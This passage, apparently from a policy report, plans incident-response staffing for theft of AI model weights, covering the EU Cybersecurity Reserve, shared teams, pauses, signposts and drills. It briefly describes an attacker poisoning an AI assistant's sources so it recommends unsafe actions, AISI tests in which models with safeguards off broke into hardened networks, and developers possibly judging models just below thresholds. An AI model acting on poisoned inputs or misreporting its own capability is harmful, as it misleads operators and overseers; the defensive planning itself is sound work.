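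The contract would need privacy rules too. Pasternak and Gaiser warn that victims may fear the government will use a retained firm to investigate them, and they recommend confidentiality protections and limits on what the firm can pass on. An AI developer would probably want the same protections to keep its information from rivals that hire the firm.

### What the EU's reserve has done so far

The EU already has a similar scheme, the Cybersecurity Reserve. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it and buys response services in advance from private firms. The Commission agreed in August 2025 to contribute €36 million (European Commission, *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025). If the money lasts three years, that is about €440,000 per member state per year, enough to pay for a few specialists in each country.

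ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) reports that the reserve and the support programme it replaced together delivered 145 services in 2025. Of these, 129 were preparedness services such as penetration tests, in which specialists look for weaknesses by attacking a system with permission. The other 16 were response retainers. Response teams helped with four incidents, only one of them under the new reserve, which became fully operational at the start of 2026.

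Users gave the response service a perfect satisfaction score, but four incidents are weak evidence of how it would cope if ten countries called on the same day. A larger test came on 10 and 11 June 2026, when about 5,000 experts took part in an exercise based on attacks on railways and ports, according to The Brussels Times' *Rail and port attacks drive EU’s first cyber defence test under*. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* reports that participants had to follow the procedures for activating the reserve.

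According to ENISA's guide, *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, users of the scheme may be able to convert unused response services into preparedness work, which partly solves the problem of paying for idle responders. This is a sensible use of the money, provided that somebody decides how many hours to keep for incidents. Otherwise, a team that spends its remaining contracted hours on a penetration test in October may not be available to respond to an incident in November.

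Slow procurement was also a problem for the reserve. In 2025, Moldova and Ukraine needed help urgently, and Moldova had an election in September. ENISA did not have time to follow the normal purchasing deadlines and check who owned the suppliers, so it used an emergency procedure that allowed direct negotiation. Ukraine joined the reserve itself in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Ukraine can now tap EU cyber support during major attacks* (2026).

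Running a reserve also takes permanent staff. ENISA had only four permanent full-time positions for this work and relied mostly on temporary staff. It reports that this led to high turnover, meant spending time on training replacements, and made it hard to recruit senior people. Contacts in national agencies may also have to get to know new colleagues repeatedly.

If model weights were stolen, the reserve would be most useful after they were released publicly. National authorities and the EU's own cyber team request its services, which are meant mainly for critical sectors such as health and energy. The reserve could therefore help hospitals whose software the stolen model had made easier to attack. It is much less suited to helping an AI developer stop the weights from being copied, which takes engineers who know the developer's servers.

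### How much could ten firms save by sharing?

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of ten AI firms has a 5% chance each month of an incident that needs 60 responders for that month. That is about a 46% chance of at least one incident a year at each firm, far above the earlier estimates for weight theft, so the example covers serious security incidents of all kinds.

If every firm has its own team, the ten firms employ 600 people between them. On average, incidents need only 30 people a month, so most of the 600 would usually be doing something else. A shared team of 120 could help two firms at once. If incidents are independent, the chance that exactly k firms need help in a month is

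P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k firms from ten. The chances for zero, one and two firms are 59.9%, 31.5% and 7.5%. That leaves about a 1.2% chance that three or more firms need help and the shared team is too small, or roughly one month in seven years.

| Size of shared team | Firms it can help at once | Months in which it is too small |
|---|---|---|
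| 60 | 1 | 8.6% |
| 120 | 2 | 1.2% |
| 180 | 3 | 0.1% |

Sharing a team of 120 instead of employing 600 people would save about $164 million a year, at $342,000 per person. That saving is large enough to justify some inconvenience for firms, such as having to agree on security checks.

The result depends on how long incidents last. If each incident needs 60 people for two months rather than one month, the team of 120 is too small in about 6.6% of months. A response to secret possession by a state could last a year, so one such case could occupy half the team for that long.

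### When one flaw hits several firms

Independence is the weakest assumption in the example. AI firms use many of the same suppliers. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK* that a compromise in the AI supply chain, which includes cloud providers, shared software libraries and update channels, can put otherwise independent organisations at risk together. Hodgson and colleagues also list the possibility of multiple attacks among the reasons cyber responses are hard to coordinate.

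Suppose a shared flaw sometimes causes incidents at all ten firms in the same month. Each firm's total chance of an incident stays at 5%, so more shared incidents mean fewer separate ones.

| Monthly chance of a flaw that hits all ten firms | Months in which 120 people are too few | Average shortage in those months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 66 people |
| 1% | 1.6% | 319 people |
| 2% | 2.3% | 428 people |
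| 5% | 5.0% | 480 people |

With a 1% monthly chance of a shared flaw, the team is too small only slightly more often than before, but the average shortage is almost five times as large. A planner who looked only at how often the team was too small would miss most of the problem. Past records may not help much either, because several years could pass without a shared flaw at that rate.

A mix of permanent and shared staff would limit the damage. Each firm could keep the 12 people who investigate and stop the copying in the interrupted case, and all ten could share another 96, enough to bring two firms up to 60 each, for a total of 216 people. If a flaw hit all ten firms, they would be 384 people short, but every firm would have engineers trying to stop the loss. With only a shared team of 120, two firms could get complete teams and the other eight would get nobody.

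The firms should agree in advance who gets help first. Otherwise, the firm that calls first or pays the most may get the whole shared team. A reasonable rule is to send the team to a firm whose weights are still being copied, because an hour's delay matters more there than at a firm whose weights were stolen last week.

### Pausing work when responders are short

A developer that cannot add responders can pause risky work to reduce the number of incidents. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer. A shortage of responders may not have been the reason in either case.

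Pausing tests of AI agents could shorten the wait for a response team faster than hiring could. Suppose the team is busy 90% of the time and half of its cases come from these tests. If the developer stops the tests, the team is busy 45% of the time and, by the queueing rule, the average wait falls from nine times the length of a case to 0.8 times.

A pause is a good substitute for response capacity when the developer's own work causes the incidents, as it did at Hugging Face. It is much weaker against an outside thief, because the weights stay on the servers after training stops. The developer would also have to remove spare copies and restrict access to the rest. A pause does nothing to stop a thief who already has a complete copy.

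Pauses are expensive, and a developer may hesitate if its competitors carry on, so it would help to decide beforehand when to pause. For example, a developer with enough responders for two serious incidents could commit to starting no new high-risk tests while two are open. The duty officer would then apply a policy that executives had already approved, instead of asking them to give up revenue during an incident.

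### How far can AI replace responders?

AI tools can already search logs much faster than people, as the Hugging Face investigation showed, but faster searches would reduce the number of responders only slightly. In the public-release case, only 15 of the 200 people investigate the theft, preserve evidence and stop further loss, so halving that group would save seven or eight people. If AI tools halved the time needed to advise each hospital or utility, from two hours to one, the number of advisers could fall from 120 to 60. Planners should therefore test AI on the task that needs the most people, as well as on the one it does best.

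Checking the results would also take skilled staff time. If a tool flagged 500 of the 17,600 actions recorded at Hugging Face as suspicious, and each took six minutes to check, the checks would take 50 hours. AI cannot sign a legal order, and hospital staff may not act on an urgent warning until they have spoken to someone they trust.

Tools can fail when responders need them. Commercial models' safeguards, for example, blocked Hugging Face's investigators. A developer that runs its investigation tools on its own servers might lose them if it disconnects those servers to stop a theft. If ten firms rely on the same AI provider, one outage could slow all ten investigations.

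An intruder could also mislead AI tools. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity company whose AI assistant reads manuals and incident records. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe action that looks reasonable, and an operator under pressure accepts it. The same could happen after a theft of model weights if an intruder changed the logs an AI tool was reading.

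Response teams can still use AI despite these problems, but they should prepare a second tool. They could keep an open model on separate computers and arrange in advance for a commercial provider to relax its safeguards for verified investigators. They should also practise working without either. A team that plans for five investigators instead of 15 because of AI should specify where the other ten would come from if the tools fail.

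### What responders cannot create during a crisis

Organizations can buy more computing power during an incident, and executives can reassign engineers. But legal powers, clearances, contracts, logs and trusted contacts take longer to put in place, and without them the extra people may have little to do.

Legal powers, such as the authority to make a cloud provider disconnect a customer, are probably the slowest to create. Existing laws can also hinder a response. The European Court of Auditors found that national security laws restrict what EU countries can tell each other about cyber incidents, according to Eunews' *Cybersecurity* (2026). The auditors also found that the EU had not formally defined how its network of national response teams should work with its network for managing cyber crises. Officials could agree on those roles more easily before a crisis than during one.

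Clearances and contracts can take months. CISA took 198 days to bring in a new employee, which would be longer than many responses last. ENISA could skip the usual steps in its emergency purchase for Moldova and Ukraine only because the EU's financial rules already contained an exception for extreme urgency. A government that wants to hire an investigation firm overnight needs a similar exception or, better, a signed contract with agreed prices and people who have already passed their checks.

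Investigators cannot recreate logs that were never kept. Shostack and Dykstra draw a similar lesson from COVID-19, when health agencies could not quickly build systems for collecting data after the disease appeared, and some US reports still arrived by fax. To prepare for weight theft, a developer should record who opens the model files and how much data leaves the servers, and keep those records where an intruder cannot erase them. This costs far less than employing another 60 investigators.

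Trusted contacts are easy to overlook because they don't appear in a budget. Shostack and Dykstra cite the Covid Crisis Group, whose experts reviewed the US response to Covid and found informal networks of scientists and doctors especially valuable. Security staff have similar networks, and a private message to someone they know can be faster than an official request. Such contacts also matter because US cyber response still depends largely on voluntary cooperation, and Hodgson and colleagues note that victims may withhold information for fear of lawsuits or reputational damage.

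Personal contacts are lost when people change jobs, so each organisation also needs a duty number that somebody always answers. A short call every few months between the developer, its cloud providers and the responsible agency would check that these numbers work and introduce new staff.

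## When should capacity be expanded, and how can it be tested?

An agency that waits for a confirmed theft before it hires more responders will get them too late. The examples below assume that recruiting and clearing staff takes nine months, which is plausible given CISA's slow hiring. Adaptive planning lets an agency start small and decide in advance what would make it expand. Exercises show whether its current staff can do what the plan assumes.

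### Plans that change with conditions

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposes a method for planning under deep uncertainty and applies it to water management in the Rhine delta. Planners take some actions immediately, take cheap steps that keep later options open, and postpone the rest until monitoring shows a need. They monitor indicators called signposts and carry out a prepared action when a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger. For a dike, the signpost might be sea level and the trigger a rise of 30 cm.

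Every action has a tipping point, the condition under which it stops meeting its objective. The date it reaches that point is its "sell-by date", which differs between scenarios. In the Rhine delta, the objectives included preventing floods and keeping water shortages no more frequent than they are now, about one every ten years. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the existing system would be good enough for about 30 years, and that improving it would add another ten. They think such dates only need to be roughly right.

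The earlier team of 109 responders also has a tipping point, at 480 organisations for each day of the deadline. The agency can keep an up-to-date estimate of how many organisations a stolen model would endanger and have a way to add advisers. It doesn't have to predict when that number would pass the tipping point.

| When to act | What the agency or developer could do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Staff a duty post with authority to disconnect servers; keep access logs; test emergency phone numbers | Useful in most thefts, and fairly cheap |
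| Prepare now, use later | Obtain legal powers over cloud providers; sign contracts; clear and train reservists | Slow to arrange during a crisis |
| When a signpost reaches its trigger | Hire more advisers, investigators or evaluators | Expensive if nobody needs them |

Keeping responders in reserve can cost much less than employing them full-time. Going from 60 full-time responders to 200 would add almost $48 million a year. If a reservist cost a tenth as much as a full-time responder (an invented figure), 140 reservists would cost about $4.8 million a year.

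The evidence for the method is limited. Haasnoot and colleagues heavily simplified their Dutch example, and they acknowledge that following one plan over time cannot prove that a planning method works without a rival plan for comparison. An AI agency may also have months to react, whereas Dutch engineers have decades to adapt to rising seas.

### Four candidate signposts

| Signpost | Who can observe it | How it could mislead |
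|---|---|---|
| A model's measured cyber or biological ability | Developers and government institutes with access to the model | Tests leave out real defenders and practical obstacles |
| An attempted intrusion | The developer, its suppliers and sometimes intelligence agencies | Better monitoring can look like more attacks |
| A failed security test | The developer and its testers | Tests vary in difficulty, and one repair may fix the problem |
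| A narrowing gap to openly available models | Anyone who can test both kinds of model | It raises the need for some responders and lowers it for others |

The latest evidence on cyber ability is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra), according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

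An agency could easily read too much into this. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats: AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no people were defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's NCSC cautioned that the test doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

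The result could also understate the danger. AISI calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the model might do better with a bigger budget or human guidance. Planners should therefore allow for both possibilities, for instance by reviewing their staffing after such a result rather than doubling it.

A developer can improve a model after its first test, so the timing of tests also matters. AISI found that a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before. A model that answers questions about biological laboratory work well may still be little help to someone who lacks equipment and practical skill.

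Attempted intrusions are closer to the event that planners fear, but the number detected depends on how good the monitoring is. A developer that finds 50 attempts after buying better monitoring may have missed 100 the year before. Failed security tests avoid this problem because the developer knows when each test took place, although outsiders may never hear the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses evaluators who work inside a developer and could send particularly serious findings to a government body. It does not settle which findings should be sent, and it warns that such reporting may make developers less willing to take part.

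Security tests also need a common standard. Without one, a developer could pass by choosing an easy standard, and nobody could compare one developer's results with another's. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness, though some of the authors work for a firm that sells such tests.

The time open models take to catch up with closed ones is the easiest signpost for outsiders to check. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts this lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate rests on two recent open models and covers only cyber ability. If it is right, an agency that starts a nine-month recruitment when a closed model comes out will get its staff two to five months after open models catch up.

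If the gap is smaller, the agency may need fewer people to remove copies of stolen weights, but hospitals may need advisers earlier, whether or not a theft occurs.

Requiring more than one signpost before hiring reduces the risk of hiring on a false alarm, but the agency will miss some real warnings. Suppose each of the four signposts has a 20% chance of a false alarm in a year, independently of the others. If any one can trigger hiring, the chance of hiring unnecessarily that year is 59%. Requiring two reduces it to 18%. The agency could start a review after one alarm and hire after two.

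### How far ahead should an agency hire?

If demand doubles every T months and new staff take L months to arrive, the agency has to order

2^(L/T)

times its present need. AISI's estimates of AI progress give a sense of how large this multiple could be. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, on an estimate from February 2026. The estimate in November 2025 was eight months. Task length here means the time a human expert would need, and the model has to succeed 80% of the time.

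Other estimates of the doubling time are similar. AISI calculated 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's data, and the research firm Lyptus found 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Multiple after nine months | A need for 60 people becomes |
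|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.2 | 131 |
| Lyptus | 5.7 months | 3.0 | 179 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 3.8 | 226 |
| METR data, calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 4.4 | 265 |

Newer models may be improving even faster. AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the trend, but it couldn't tell whether this was the start of a new one. The Zero Energy result doesn't update the 4.7-month figure, because AISI calculated that figure from shorter, separate tasks rather than simulated networks.

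These figures do not measure response demand, which may grow at a different rate. Better models do not increase the number of hospitals, and a court order takes no longer when the stolen model is more capable. If each doubling of task length added only 10% to the work, the agency would need 1.2 times its current staff after nine months, or 72 people instead of 226. Nobody has measured how workload grows with model ability, but that relationship affects the staffing estimate far more than whether task length doubles every 4.7 or eight months.

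Faster recruitment makes the forecast less important. If cleared reservists could start within three months, the multiple would fall from 3.8 to 1.6 for a doubling time of 4.7 months, and from 2.2 to 1.3 for a doubling time of eight months.

The doubling times are more useful for choosing a trigger, because the trigger can be a task length. Suppose an agency needs about nine months to recruit extra staff and wants them in place by the time models can complete 40-hour cyber tasks. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, the agency should start recruiting when models can complete tasks of about 10.6 hours. If it doubles every eight months, the agency could wait until models can complete 18.3-hour tasks.

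The longest task in AISI's test set takes 12 hours, so the tests could barely detect the first trigger and would miss the second. Mythos Preview has already completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. An agency using the 10.6-hour trigger would probably have started recruiting by now, and it needs a harder test to detect its next trigger.

### Developers' if-then commitments

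AI developers already use a kind of trigger. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take certain safety or security measures if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. For example, it might promise to restrict access to the weights before it trains a model that can attack well-defended networks. Mengesha and colleagues see the advantage as being able to decide who will act and how without having to predict when action will be needed.

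They also identify two weaknesses. Thresholds differ substantially between developers, and there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. A developer under commercial pressure could decide that its model is just below the threshold.

Published commitments generally concern testing, safeguards and security, and none appears to require a specific number of responders at a given threshold. Under a simple staffing commitment, a developer whose model completes a network attack like Zero Energy would have 12 engineers reachable within 30 minutes at any hour before using the model more widely. An outside assessor could check this with one phone call at night.

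The same idea could apply to governments. Mengesha and colleagues argue that, well before a model crosses a threshold, states need to know who will act and with what authority and resources. A government that needs nine months to recruit staff would need an earlier threshold than the developer, which can reassign its engineers in days.

### When to escalate an incident

Signposts help an agency decide when to build capacity. Once an incident begins, a duty officer also needs a rule for deciding whom to call. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The right-hand column applies them to weight theft.

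| Criterion | Question | In a weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Perhaps not, if a person copied the file |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this field, such as military use? | Usually not |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, removal of weights or loss of the developer's control? | Yes |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | Possibly, if developers share a supplier |
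| 5. Harm | Has severe harm of a recognised type occurred? | Perhaps not yet |
| 6. Spread | Does containment need other countries? | Often |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Possibly, since nobody can recall a copy |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness elsewhere? | Yes, if engineers interrupted the copying |

The third criterion is the most important for theft because it applies before anyone has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues compare it to international health rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. They argue that early escalation is justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the harm. Weight theft fits the last condition well because the developer may see the file leave, but the harm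 happens on other people's computers.

However, an incident that fails the first criterion isn't checked against the rest, so a strict reader could rule out a human burglar's theft of model weights before reaching the third criterion, which covers weight theft. Moving the third criterion to the top would fix this.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. None of the ten involved the theft of model weights, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

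The criteria determine who should hear about an incident but don't specify how many people should respond. An agency could set its own numbers, such as five people for an alert and 20 for an escalation, so that the duty officer at least has a starting point on the first night. It could then adjust them as it learns more.

### What exercises measure

| Type of exercise | What happens | What it measures | What it misses |
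|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | People talk through a scenario | Whether they agree on roles, powers and decisions | How long the work takes |
| Live drill | People carry out the tasks at an announced time | Working time, and whether tools and contacts function | Whether anyone would notice a real theft |
| Unannounced test | Testers stage an incident without warning the responders | Detection, and how quickly people respond at night | Work that would be too disruptive to stage |

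An unannounced test for weight theft could use a harmless file as large as the real weights. Testers would try to copy it off the server, and the developer would record when somebody noticed, how much of the file had been copied by then, and who had authority to disconnect the server.

Little has been published about exercises on AI incidents. CISA ran two in 2024 but appears to have released no timings, so these exercises can't show how many responders a theft would need. Europe's exercise in June 2026 was much larger, but it dealt with attacks on railways and ports.

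The Hugging Face incident was, in effect, an unannounced test of OpenAI's responders. Staff looked into a real warning and let the work continue. A discussion exercise might not have revealed this problem, because participants usually know that the alert matters.

AI models could make realistic drills cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At that price, a developer could in principle attack a copy of its own network every week for less than $9,000 a year, not counting the cost of the staff who defend it. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulated networks, which would make its results more useful for planning a response.

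### Using a result to revise a target

If each suspension takes two hours, the earlier target of suspending access at ten cloud providers within 12 hours requires only two teams of three.

A live drill should record working time and waiting time separately, because both affect how many teams the agency needs. Suppose the drill finds that each suspension takes five hours. If a team has to finish with one provider before it contacts the next, it can deal with only two in 12 hours, and the agency needs five teams, or 15 people. If the team instead works for the first 1.5 hours and then waits 3.5 hours for the provider to act, it can contact the next provider during the wait. Each of the two original teams could then send its fifth order after 7.5 hours, and the last provider would act after 11, so six people would still be enough.

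If one provider doesn't answer until morning, extra staff won't help. The agency needs either a night contact at that provider or a law requiring the provider to have one, and it should repeat the drill once that is in place.

The plan's 120 hospital advisers are enough if each organisation needs two hours of help. If a drill with 20 organisations finds that they need an average of three hours, the estimate rises to 180 advisers.

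Twenty organisations are a small sample. If the standard deviation of the times is about two hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average corresponds to a team of roughly 124 to 236 people. A drill with 80 organisations would narrow that to about 153 to 207. The agency could reasonably use 180 as a provisional target and run a larger drill before it hires the last 50.

Only new evidence about how quickly attackers use the model would justify extending the five-day deadline. Extending it to eight days after a bad drill result would bring the estimate back below 120, but the drill measured only how long the help takes, so it gives no reason to think hospitals can safely wait longer.
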